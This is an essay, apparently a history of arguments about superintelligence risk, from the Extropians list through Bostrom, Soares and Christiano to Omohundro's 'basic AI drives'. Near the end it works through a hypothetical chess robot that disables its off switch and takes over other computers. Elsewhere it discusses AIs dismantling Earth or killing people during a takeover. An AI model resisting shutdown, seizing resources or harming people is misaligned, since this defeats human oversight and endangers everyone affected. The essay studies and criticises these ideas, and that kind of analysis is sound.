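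Bradbury drew the opposite conclusion from a halt in progress. In July 2001, still arguing with Hanson, he now claimed that natural selection fails once the singularity levels off. Brown's reasoning seems stronger, because when nobody can get ahead by inventing something, taking more matter is one of the few ways left to do it. Brown would be wrong only if the Powers were secure enough to ignore one another, or had agreed to leave one another's property alone.

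### What it would cost to leave Earth alone

Suppose that an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a gap so that light still reaches Earth. From the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius r, about 6,371 kilometres. The light spreads over a sphere of radius d, about 150 million kilometres. Earth's share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

However, sunlight is the most favourable resource to measure. Bradbury insisted that superintelligences would run short of construction material, not energy, and his paper estimated the useful material in a solar system at about 10²⁶ kilograms. Earth's mass is 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, or 6% of that.

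| What the AI has and wants more of | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| The Sun's light | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| The Solar System's construction material, on Bradbury's estimate | 6% |
| The light of 200 billion Suns | 1 part in 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
| The construction material of 200 billion such systems | 1 part in 3.3 trillion |

The pressure from competition also depends on these shares. Suppose two civilisations grow by 1% a year, and one gives up a fixed share of its growth to spare Earth. If it gives up only Earth's sunlight, after 2,000 years it is behind its rival by about one part in 100 million. If it gives up 6%, it is less than a third of its rival's size. So competition gives an AI a strong reason to dismantle planets while it is confined to one solar system, but hardly any reason to close a small gap in its solar collectors.

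If 2.2 billion AIs each owned an equal share of the Sun's light, any one of them could double its share by taking the light that falls on Earth, even though leaving that light to people would barely affect the AIs as a group. People would then need the AIs to enforce property rights on one another, as Hanson had hoped in 1996 that they would.

It also matters when the AI makes the choice. Before it has any industry in space, Earth is nearly everything it can use.

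Even when the cost is tiny, it settles nothing alone. An AI that compares the two options will spare us if

value to it of our survival > cost to it of our survival

If the left side is zero, the AI takes Earth if the right side is even slightly above zero. This is what Bostrom meant by "however slightly". The right side would be zero if the AI could achieve its goal with less than it already had, or if our atoms were worth less to it than the effort of collecting them. Otherwise, the AI would need some reason to keep us, and the larger the right side, the stronger that reason would have to be.

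### An octillionth for humans

In March 1999, the list was also discussing whether anyone could trust a person whose mind had been copied into a computer and made superintelligent. In a message that Lorrey quotes, Lee Daniel Crocker said he wouldn't trust himself. He said he was altruistic because he needed other people's cooperation to get what he wanted. If he became superintelligent and determined that some of humanity's atoms would serve "a better purpose", he would put his commitment to rationality above his commitment to humanity.

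Michael Lorrey proposed choosing people of proven integrity and imposing fixed rules on the first roughly 10,000, until there were enough of them to restrain one another. Yudkowsky doubted integrity would last. He wrote that people evolved it because they are fallible, have different goals and can hurt each other. He would never use humans for spare atoms, but he expected a superintelligent version of him would no longer have the reasons behind that rule and might decide differently.

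Yudkowsky then thought of a reason that might still apply to a Power. If Powers always killed the species that built them, other species might find out and refuse to build any. Even if only one species in a septillion (10²⁴) would refuse, he wrote, it would be "entirely logical" for a Power to spend an octillionth (10⁻²⁷) of all available resources on running humans.

To see why, let V be the value of what a Power can do with all its resources. Let c be the fraction of species that would refuse to build a Power if they expected it to kill them, and s the share of resources that a Power spends on its makers. If every Power kills its makers, the average value per species is (1 − c)V, because a fraction c of species never build one. If every Power spares them, no species refuses and the average is (1 − s)V. Sparing is better whenever s is smaller than c. On Yudkowsky's figures, c is a thousand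 times s, so the value gained by sparing the makers is a thousand times the value given up.

How many people an octillionth could support depends on how much the Power has. An octillionth of the Sun's output is 0.4 watts, while a human body uses about 100. If the Power had 200 billion Suns, an octillionth of their output would be 77 gigawatts, or 13 watts for each of the six billion people then alive. If it had a billion trillion Suns, roughly the number of stars in the observable universe, an octillionth would be about 2,200 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky wrote of "running" humans, which suggests software and would presumably take less energy than sustaining bodies. The calculation would hold even if the Power did not leave Earth or its inhabitants as they are.

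The multiplication is correct, but several of its inputs are doubtful. The argument requires the Power to value what other species' Powers achieve. A Power that had found the correct values might do so, but one that only wanted to maximise its own computing power would gain nothing when strangers in another galaxy built something else. The fraction c is also a guess, and a very small one. Even if every star we can see had its own intelligent species, one in a septillion of them would be only a thousandth of a species. With chances that small, an equally tiny effect in the other direction could cancel the benefit. For example, a few species might refuse to build a Power because it would waste resources on preserving them, and nobody can say which group would be larger.

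The species that might refuse must also know what our Power did. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know how they would, but suggested "time cameras", reasoning from the Great Filter, or "just following the same logic." The last is the most plausible, but it requires that Powers everywhere reason alike and that other species can work out what that reasoning leads to. Those species could then predict how their own Power would treat them without observing anyone else's. Yudkowsky evidently didn't find the argument very reassuring, because in the same message he put our chances at the hands of the Powers at fifty-fifty.

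### The argument since 2023

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, a close colleague of Yudkowsky, returned to Bostrom's question about a mind that is better off with our atoms. He considered an AI that was completely indifferent to people. It could burn the biosphere for fuel, or freeze it by enclosing the Sun. When people ask why it wouldn't mine asteroids instead, Soares answers that it could mine asteroids and also burn the biosphere, which would be worthwhile if the biosphere contained more energy than the AI would use to get it. He added that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, so an AI would be safer without them.

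The fuel is worth very little by an AI's standards. Burning all living things on Earth, roughly a trillion tonnes of dry matter, would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 1/20,000 of a second. That might still be useful to an AI on its first day, before it had solar collectors in space. Soares's test doesn't require a large gain, though, so the small figure doesn't refute him.

Paul Christiano replied that Soares should have put numbers on it. Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought keeping Earth habitable would mainly delay the AI, by perhaps a month, while it industrialised more carefully. A rough calculation supports his estimate. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, and the farthest ones that a ship near the speed of light could still reach are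 about 16 billion light years away. That boundary closes in by roughly one light year every year, so a month's delay would shrink the volume of the reachable universe by about one part in 65 billion.

Because so few resources were at stake, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh them. Most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their income, about $100 a year for the whole world, on preserving nature or respecting gods they don't believe in. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care about us less than that.

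In a 2024 essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky argued that we can't rely on a superintelligence to spare us just because doing so would use little of its resources. He observed that a man with $170 billion will not give you $77 just because he can afford it, and $77 is the same share of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost him more than $600 billion. An AI would likewise have countless other things it could spare as easily as us, such as the scenery of every other planet, so it would have to want to keep something about us in particular.

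Very rich people do give money away when they care about the cause. This is Christiano's point, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's. The disagreement is over how likely an AI is to care about people by accident. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly is nearly as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good values. Lorrey, who was much more hopeful in 1999, expected people to build AIs as companions that were cheaper to raise than children, and thought that most of these would care about humans as parents.

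Christiano also listed reasons for cooperation that don't require affection. Humans might run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward those that behave kindly, so an AI that really had taken over could never be sure it wasn't being tested. He also mentioned evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same. This resembles Yudkowsky's "same logic" of 1999. Soares wrote that the idea had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely.

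Christiano still thought an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. He argued that AIs acting as a group would gain almost nothing by industrialising a few days sooner, but a single AI that did so could take a much larger share of resources from the others. Brown had made the same point in 1999 about civilisations that mobilise everything. Soares expected such conflicts to be short because he thought a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead, a question on which Hanson and Bostrom had disagreed in 1996.

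Christiano also worried that weak AIs might kill people during a takeover because they couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. A commenter replied to Soares that a strong AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human, using few resources compared with those needed to keep the human alive. That is a good answer to the danger that people would build a rival, but only once the AI is strong enough to provide the police.

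Soares conceded that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expected it to build an improved version of whatever it liked about us, which he did not count as letting us live. He pointed out that people who set out to preserve the natural world might also decide to redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. So to let us live, an AI must both find people worth an octillionth of its resources and prefer the people who already exist to anything else it could make with that share.

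## How Eliezer Yudkowsky came to think superintelligence dangerous

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky was in more of a hurry to build a superintelligence than almost anyone else on the Extropians mailing list. He now argues that one would spare us only if it wanted to keep something about us in particular. Enough of his dated writing survives to trace the change. He gave up his reasons for optimism one at a time, and for several years he still wanted a superintelligence built.

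### In a hurry, 1996–1999

Yudkowsky got the idea of the Singularity from a collection of Vinge's stories. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading Vinge's remark that the world would pass beyond our understanding, agreeing with it, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, aged seventeen, he published the essay "Staring Into The Singularity". He announced it to the list in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), saying that it included the "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He called this interim because he expected a superintelligence to discover the real meaning. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors".

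In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, so he wanted to build a "seed AI" before it arrived. A seed AI is a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005. In March 1999 he thought 2020 the most realistic date for such an AI to become superintelligent, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. By these estimates, the war would come first unless somebody sped up AI. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving.

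No such war had happened by 2015, so the deadline was a bad guess. The deadline explains only why he thought the project was urgent. He also thought it was safe, or at least right, because of his beliefs about morality.

### Why he expected it to be moral

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls being told when he was young that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was obviously false, because he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee. He concluded that a superintelligence would be supermoral.

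Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, made a proper argument of this. With one step that he spelled out only later, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Some goals are worth pursuing whatever anybody happens to want, and there are true answers about which ones they are.
2. A superintelligence would be much better than people at finding true answers.
3. A mind that keeps redesigning itself will keep the goals it can justify and lose the arbitrary ones.
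4. So a superintelligence will end up pursuing what is really worth pursuing, whatever goals its makers gave it.
5. If nothing is really worth pursuing, it doesn't matter what anyone builds, so we can ignore that possibility.

On this view, nobody needs to choose the machine's values. The third premise would also remove the circularity in Good's 1982 idea of asking the machine about ethics, because the machine would correct itself.

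He believed the third premise because arbitrary goals have nothing to support them, so they could fade with each redesign and, once gone, would not come back. He gave an 85% chance that beyond some level of intelligence the justified goals were certain to prevail, at least in any AI people could design. He thought it only "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence would keep goals its programmers had chosen, and he warned everyone not to try to make one that did. Within three years he was trying to design an AI with goals that would last.

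The premise leaves out that a mind has to judge possible redesigns of itself by the goals it has now. Someone who loves music would refuse an operation that made her cleverer but indifferent to music, even though she can't prove that music matters. An AI with an arbitrary goal would have the same reason to check that each new version kept that goal. Some goals might still drift by accident, but that drift wouldn't lead the AI towards the truth.

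The fifth premise is a piece of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that something is really worth pursuing, and G what we gain in that case by building a superintelligence. The expected gain is then

p × G + (1 − p) × 0

so building is right if G is positive, however small p is. The zero assumes that if there are no objective values, it makes no difference whether everyone dies. Most people would disagree, and would put a large negative number there. Suppose p is 10%, G is 1, and being killed for no good reason counts as −1. The expected gain is then 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8.

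### Ethical, but perhaps not kind

By September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that "the Powers will be ethical", he told the list, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking us apart for spare atoms, since simple efficiency might require it. Bostrom had asked in 1996 whether we should let superintelligences annihilate us if they saw that it was for the best. Yudkowsky was now prepared to say yes, and asked whether it was so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater".

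In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that our prospects depended on three questions: whether superintelligences would need atoms for anything, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade us by force.

| Do they need atoms? | Do they value humans? | What happens to us |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | We die |
| Yes | Yes | We become superintelligences or stay human, whichever is more efficient |
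| No | Yes | They upgrade us, or let us stay human until we grow up |
| No | No | They leave us alone, or give us all the computing capacity we want |

He claimed to see excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and said that they changed every month. (He also listed an early version of his octillionth argument, with a quintillionth as the humans' share, and rated it a low probability.)

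Yudkowsky wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly depended on whether the chances of these outcomes were 0% or 90%. That is alarming, but it follows from his premises. If the machine kills us only when that is the right thing to do, the chance that it will kill us is not a reason to avoid building it.

### Who should transcend first

Other subscribers were less willing to die for the ultimate good. One, who signed himself den Otter, thought the first superintelligence would probably destroy everyone else, because it would see other rising powers as a threat and find killing them easier than subduing them. With nanotechnology, he thought, it would need nobody's help and could leave the planet, grow into an armed ball of computing matter, and bombard the Earth.

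Peter McCluskey answered him on 20 August 1998. People already differ in how fast they think, he argued, and nobody has conquered the world that way. An attempt would unite billions of minds against the attacker, and they could turn off the power to the world's computers. Nor could the attacker quickly rule out the existence of older civilisations that exterminate malevolent superintelligences. He also doubted that the first one would be fast. If people made it by copying a brain, it would waste much of its computing power on imitating the quirks of neurons, and if they wrote it from scratch, parts of it would run slowly. Computers were still worse than people at Go. (That evidence has since expired, as AlphaGo showed.)

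In den Otter's story, the superintelligence kills because rivals are catching up. McCluskey's best objection was that rivals could hardly catch up with a machine that thought thousands of times faster than they did, and that it could stay ahead by sabotaging a few important laboratories. Den Otter replied that the machine might be strong enough to stop its competitors before it was clever enough to do so gently. Such a dangerous period could well occur, and Christiano later worried about something similar. Its length would depend on how quickly the machine improved, and neither McCluskey nor den Otter had evidence about that.

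Yudkowsky had asked whether anyone could be certain enough to deliberately avoid a Singularity brought about by AI. They would have to be sure that morality was subjective, that their own morality was correct, that AI Powers would kill them and that human Powers would be their friends. Den Otter replied on 25 March 1999 that it didn't matter whether morality was objective, because he would ignore an objective morality that told him to die. He considered any Power other than himself an unacceptable threat, whether it had started as a program or a person, so he thought a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself." If nanotechnology made the Earth too dangerous in the meantime, he proposed waiting on Mars.

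Yudkowsky thought it would take far too long for a human to become the first Power. He estimated that it could happen in 2025 at the earliest, and more realistically in 2040. He also thought the nanotechnology required was far more advanced than what one person would need to destroy the world.

Later that day, answering Lorrey in the same thread, Yudkowsky wrote that predicting how the Powers would treat us was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still favoured going ahead, because he thought the chance of good treatment was ten times that of all other happy outcomes combined. Staking everyone's life on a coinflip is a terrible bet unless the alternative is almost certain death, so his case depended heavily on his forecast of war. He hadn't changed his mind by December, when he wrote that whatever came after AI was probably better than leaving human minds in charge until they blew themselves up.

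Den Otter's rule defeats itself if many people adopt it, because each would have to stop all the others. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, rejected it by defining "Singularitarian" to exclude anybody who wanted a private Singularity and would count another person's success as a failure. But den Otter had also accused Yudkowsky of worrying too much about "monkeys with fancy toys" and too little about minds beyond anything we can imagine. Yudkowsky has since come to agree that such minds are the greater danger.

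### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build a superintelligence. They planned for a private team to develop a seed AI in three stages. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had expected public opposition and wanted supporters to be ready to fight any regulation of AI, or evade it if it passed. If necessary, the programmers could move to Australia or China.

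The first clear sign of a deeper change is a passage in his April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles*. He remembered having been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and that this meant kindness and love. He now marked the first belief "probably true" and the second "unknown". The invention of Friendly AI had complicated matters. He then wrote that if no objective morality exists, he would choose "Apotheosis", a future of endless growth for every human being.

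Yudkowsky's older argument counted every outcome as zero if there were no correct values for an AI to discover, so that possibility dropped out of the calculation. Once he preferred one future to another even in that case, it mattered what the AI would do, and somebody had to make sure that it would do something good. But he had not yet given up the old view. The same document still includes a "Shiva-Singularity", in which superintelligence exterminates humanity, as a goal that everyone might share.

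In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to show how to design a benevolent AI. One of his main ideas was that the AI should treat its current goals as an imperfect description of what its programmers intended, so that it would welcome corrections instead of resisting them. This would answer the objection about the music lover, since the AI would not regard its present goals as final. But it would still need the right idea of what counts as a correction, which people would have to get right at the start. Yudkowsky still wanted to build the machine, and in his list of policies he marked giving up the technology with a minus sign and selective support for it with a plus.

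In 1997 Yudkowsky had wanted a machine to find out what every possible mind ought to want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) instead proposed a Friendly AI that would work out what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. He also admitted that "superintelligence" was a misleading name for what he was describing, a process with no particular tendency towards wisdom, and suggested "Really Powerful Optimization Process" as more accurate.

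### The premise he gave up

Yudkowsky (2008) reviewed his mistakes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* and several neighbouring blog posts. His main diagnosis, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, is that he had thought of "should" as a kind of pure force that would move any mind that understood it. He had then assumed, without noticing, that whatever moved every mind this way must be what humans mean by "right".

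He warned that he didn't trust his memory and couldn't bear to reread his old work. The old work largely supports his later account. In *Singularity Analysis* he wrote that the possibility of a meaningless life "cancels out" of decisions about what to work on. But he was less certain in 1998 than that account suggests. He gave that 85% figure and conceded that the ultimate good might be bad for us.

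Yudkowsky also blamed his methods of reasoning. He had been good at refuting other people's arguments but had never attacked his own as hard. When he couldn't define "intelligence" or "meaning", he told himself that he had to act on his best guess because nanoweapons were coming. He later concluded that having a reason to hurry doesn't make a vague design safe.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a short statement of the position Yudkowsky ended up with, from a list of claims Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny: "AIs are not automatically nice; moral internalism is false." Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but was unsure about the rest because it was so full of jargon.

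Yudkowsky diagnosed the mistake correctly. If somebody discovered an argument that made every mind that heard it commit murder, we would learn something frightening about minds, but we wouldn't conclude that murder is right. So even if all superintelligences converge on something, it need not be good.

There is also good reason to doubt that any one argument could persuade every mind to act on it. If a perfect knowledge of ethics were stored in the same computer as a chess program, the program would play the same moves as before unless a programmer connected that knowledge to the part that chooses moves. A program that searches for the correct values has a similar problem. It needs some test for recognising them, and if its designers choose a bad test, it will select the wrong values with high confidence.

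This shows that an intelligent machine could understand morality and ignore it, but not how often people would build such a machine. The general form of this claim is the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky was therefore right to stop relying on intelligent minds to converge on morality, but to justify his present confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone, he also needs an argument about how hard it is to give a machine good goals.

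### The best case for moral convergence today

The best current argument for convergence starts from the fact that nobody can write out a complete final goal for a very capable AI. It doesn't require morality to exert a force on every mind. An instruction like "serve human beings" is vague, so the machine has to interpret it by considering what its makers meant and fitting many partial, conflicting aims into a consistent whole, which is roughly what people do when they reason about ethics. A machine that plans ahead must also weigh what it wants now against what later versions of itself will want. Those versions may differ from it considerably, and if it gives weight to their aims, it is hard to see why it should give none to the aims of other people.

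Humans have sometimes made moral progress by applying a value they already held, as when people who believed in freedom came to see that they had no good reason to deny it to slaves.

The main reply is that a mind can be consistent and still monstrous. A machine that wants only to compute more can, without any mistake in logic, care about its later versions because they will compute more, and about nobody else. The people who turned against slavery, by contrast, already cared about something that the argument could extend. Understanding what its makers intended isn't enough to make a machine want the same thing, either. We know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet many of us use contraception.

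A defender of convergence can answer that AI developers now train their systems on vast amounts of human writing, so these systems start from human moral ideas instead of having to discover them. That makes convergence more plausible. But the safety would then come from the training rather than the intelligence, and it would depend on whether the training had taught the system to care about those ideas or only to understand them. The objection to relying on convergence seems stronger the more people want a guarantee, because convergence may happen in some machines, but nobody has given a reason to expect it in all of them.

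### The Extropians meet again, 2026

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online with More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, another prominent member of the old list. Peter Voss, who in 1996 had vowed to die trying rather than let AI replace him, introduced them. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate from a firmly transhumanist, pro-AI point of view.

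More emphasised the danger of not using advanced AI. He said that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help prevent it. Yudkowsky had argued much the same in *The Singularitarian Principles*, where he wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he wanted his four grandparents to live to see the Singularity.

On that figure, a year's delay would mean about 55 million more deaths, or 0.7% of the world's population, if AI would end death as soon as it arrived. Even counting only people now alive, the delay is then worth it if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI took decades to cure ageing, or cured only part of it, an even smaller reduction would be enough. More's argument is strong for people who think the danger is tiny or that delay wouldn't reduce it, but it can't show that either is true.

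Yudkowsky said that nobody can inspect large language models well enough to know why they do what they do, and that a superintelligence built the same way would inevitably lead to human extinction. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and said he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

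In 2000 Yudkowsky had argued that banning a dangerous technology leaves it to rogue states and terrorists. The bombing is his answer to that objection. It could work while building a superintelligence takes huge data centres that governments can find. It would work much less well if researchers learned to build one with modest equipment, or if the country that broke the treaty had nuclear weapons.

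In Mindplex's account, the main alternative to Yudkowsky's demand for perfect safety came from other participants, whom it doesn't name. They preferred several imperfect layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. People manage most dangers this way, and it works when the failures are independent and somebody survives to repair the damage. A superintelligence looking for the holes might find a way through every layer at once. Some participants also suggested that language models are only tools for building a later, more transparent kind of AI. If so, Yudkowsky's objection to black boxes might not apply to that later AI, though people would still have to choose its goals.

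Sandberg's only reported contribution concerns the "paperclip maximiser", the standard example of an AI that kills people because it can use their atoms for something else. He and Yudkowsky each thought they might have invented it.

Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known one another for decades, but that "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer took this as a reason to accept some misalignment with AI too. People do get along without sharing all their values, but these four were about equally powerful, and none of them could have destroyed the planet over a disagreement.

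## The arguments in published work, 2000–2014

Between 2000 and 2014, arguments that had circulated on the Extropians' email list appeared in a national magazine, academic journals and books from Oxford University Press. In the published versions, the arguments had names, defined terms and explicit premises that philosophers could attack. The first version to reach a wide audience came from outside the list.

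### Joy's proposal to give up some research

In the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and got part of Kurzweil's next book from him. Joy was troubled by a passage it quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski described people letting machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became so complicated that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Machines would gain power without people deliberately handing it over or the machines seizing it. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

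*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) paired this with a passage from Moravec's book *Robot*. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robot industries to do the same to people in a completely free market, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this for a while by taxing the robots. The passage at least says how people would lose their property, which *Pigs in Cyberspace* had left unclear.

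Joy's own main fear was that an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or a robot might copy itself, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought small groups could create the new dangers because they would require only knowledge, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants. He considered defensive shields and escape into space, but thought that a shield could itself attack the biosphere and that our problems would follow us to other planets. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

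He cited biological weapons as a precedent, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the convention of 1972 banned them. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check because companies would be doing the work. Checking it would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and trade secrets, and scientists willing to blow the whistle.

The ban on biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to discover it. That supports what he wrote about verification but undermines his description of the ban as a "shining example". Giving up a weapon with little military use is also easier than giving up a technology that might cure diseases and make its owners rich.

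Joy's case about AI was thin. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, and thought it would be only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species. He didn't discuss what the robots would want, beyond quoting Moravec on competition.

### The replies to Joy

*Wired* printed letters from 85 readers, and in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) an Extropian was disappointed that most were favourable, since the Extropians' own mailing list had criticised Joy harshly. Max More set out the Extropy Institute's official objections in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought that six billion people would never all agree to give up the technologies Joy feared, that responsible people would disarm themselves if only they did so, and that it was wrong to withhold cures from the dying. He granted that "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI" was a real danger,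 and hoped that people would avoid it by merging with the machines. In February 2001 Yudkowsky told the list that the threats Joy described were more or less real and that only his remedies were unworkable.

Max More wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster to defend themselves. This could work against germs or tiny machines if the defences arrived first. It would help much less against AI if nobody can control a superintelligence, no matter who builds it first.

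Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and thought they disagreed only over how much to relinquish. He expected a broad ban to drive research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the wild. He also cited a design by Ralph Merkle in which each replicator must fetch its instructions from a secure central server. This is a sensible precaution with a mindless replicator, but a superintelligence could try to break into the server.

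John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who both worked with Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They recalled that people in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protests, regulators and worried neighbours had slowed nuclear power to a crawl. They joked that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", taking one step and assuming all the others will be easy. They also argued that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted by alarming people into action. On that view, Joy's alarm was useful even if his forecast was wrong, and they thanked him for it.

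Brown and Duguid were less convincing about robots. They dismissed the threat largely because robots couldn't learn in any significant way and computers were nowhere near the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. Machines can now learn and use language at that level, so this argument no longer holds. The argument about society has held up better, although in the nuclear case protests and treaties have still left thousands of warheads in place.

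### Existential risks and paperclips, 2002–2003

Bostrom named the subject in *Existential Risks* (2002). He classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers AI outcomes that people survive, such as a superintelligence with faulty goals that keeps everyone alive but rules the world badly forever, or one that permanently serves the wishes of a small group.

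He gave two practical reasons for treating these risks separately. People usually learn to manage a danger by experiencing it, which is impossible if the first disaster leaves no second chance. Everyone also benefits when anyone reduces such a risk, so each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

Bostrom listed the sudden ways in which intelligent life might end, roughly from most to least likely. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In his one-paragraph entry on superintelligence, somebody asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the Solar System into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

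Clemmensen had described this side effect in 1996, but Bostrom added a diagnosis, that the programmers had turned a subgoal into a "supergoal". The person wants the answer for the sake of something else, such as a better bridge or the pleasure of knowing, and would drop the problem if it threatened those things, whereas the machine has no goal except the answer. Bostrom also lists hostile aliens, but as a very slow disaster in the distant future that we can safely leave to our descendants.

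In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom replaced the mathematical problem with paperclips. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then increasing amounts of space, into factories. This goal involves neither hatred nor a desire for power, so malice can't explain the harm. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Eden concluded after years of collecting arguments on both sides that nearly all serious accounts of the danger concern indifference, and that critics often attack the plot of *The Terminator* instead.

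In the same 2003 paper, Bostrom still favoured building superintelligence fairly soon. He reasoned that if it arrived before advanced nanotechnology, it could protect people from nanotechnology, whereas in the other order they would have to survive both. For example, if nanotechnology had a 10% chance of killing everyone and superintelligence a 30% chance, the total risk would be 30% with superintelligence first and 37% with nanotechnology first (10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%). But the extra time might make superintelligence safer, and if its risk fell from 30% to below about 22%, waiting would be the better choice.

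### Omohundro's chess robot, 2008

Bostrom's calculator and paperclip maker both have goals that happen to require a lot of matter. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to show that advanced machines generally would seek a lot of it. His 2008 conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, begins with a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

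He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless somebody counteracts it. He expected such a machine to improve itself, make its goals explicit and consistent, protect those goals from alteration, and avoid fooling itself with counterfeit success. (This last problem was already known from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, in which one rule earned a high score by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries.) The last two drives on his list were self-protection and the acquisition and efficient use of resources.

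These follow from the standard theory of rational choice. An agent that maximises expected utility considers each action *a* it could take, multiplies the probability of each possible outcome *o* by the utility of that outcome, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins from now on. If it stays on, it will win 100. There is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight, before it has won any. Disabling the switch would take time, so the robot would win two fewer games, but its chance of staying on would rise to 90%. Taking over other people's computers would make it a better player, and it would win 130 games in all.

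| What the robot does | Chance it stays on | Wins if it stays on | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just plays chess | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Disables the switch | 90% | 98 | 88.2 |
| Takes over the computers | 50% | 130 | 65 |
| Does both | 90% | 128 | 115.2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the robot could misbehave without greed or fear of death. Its expected wins are the second column multiplied by the third, and each kind of misbehaviour raises the number in one of those columns. The arithmetic would be much the same if the robot cared about proving theorems or serving tea. This reasoning supplies the motive missing from Good's story about the off switch and Vinge's about the locked house.

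The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot judges actions by their effects on the world and knows that it has a switch. An ordinary chess program compares positions on a board, and no position on the board includes the switch.
- More resources always help. A robot that wanted to win just one more game would have little use for the extra computers, though it would still protect itself until it had won.
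- Its goal gives no weight to the owner's wishes or to other people's property.
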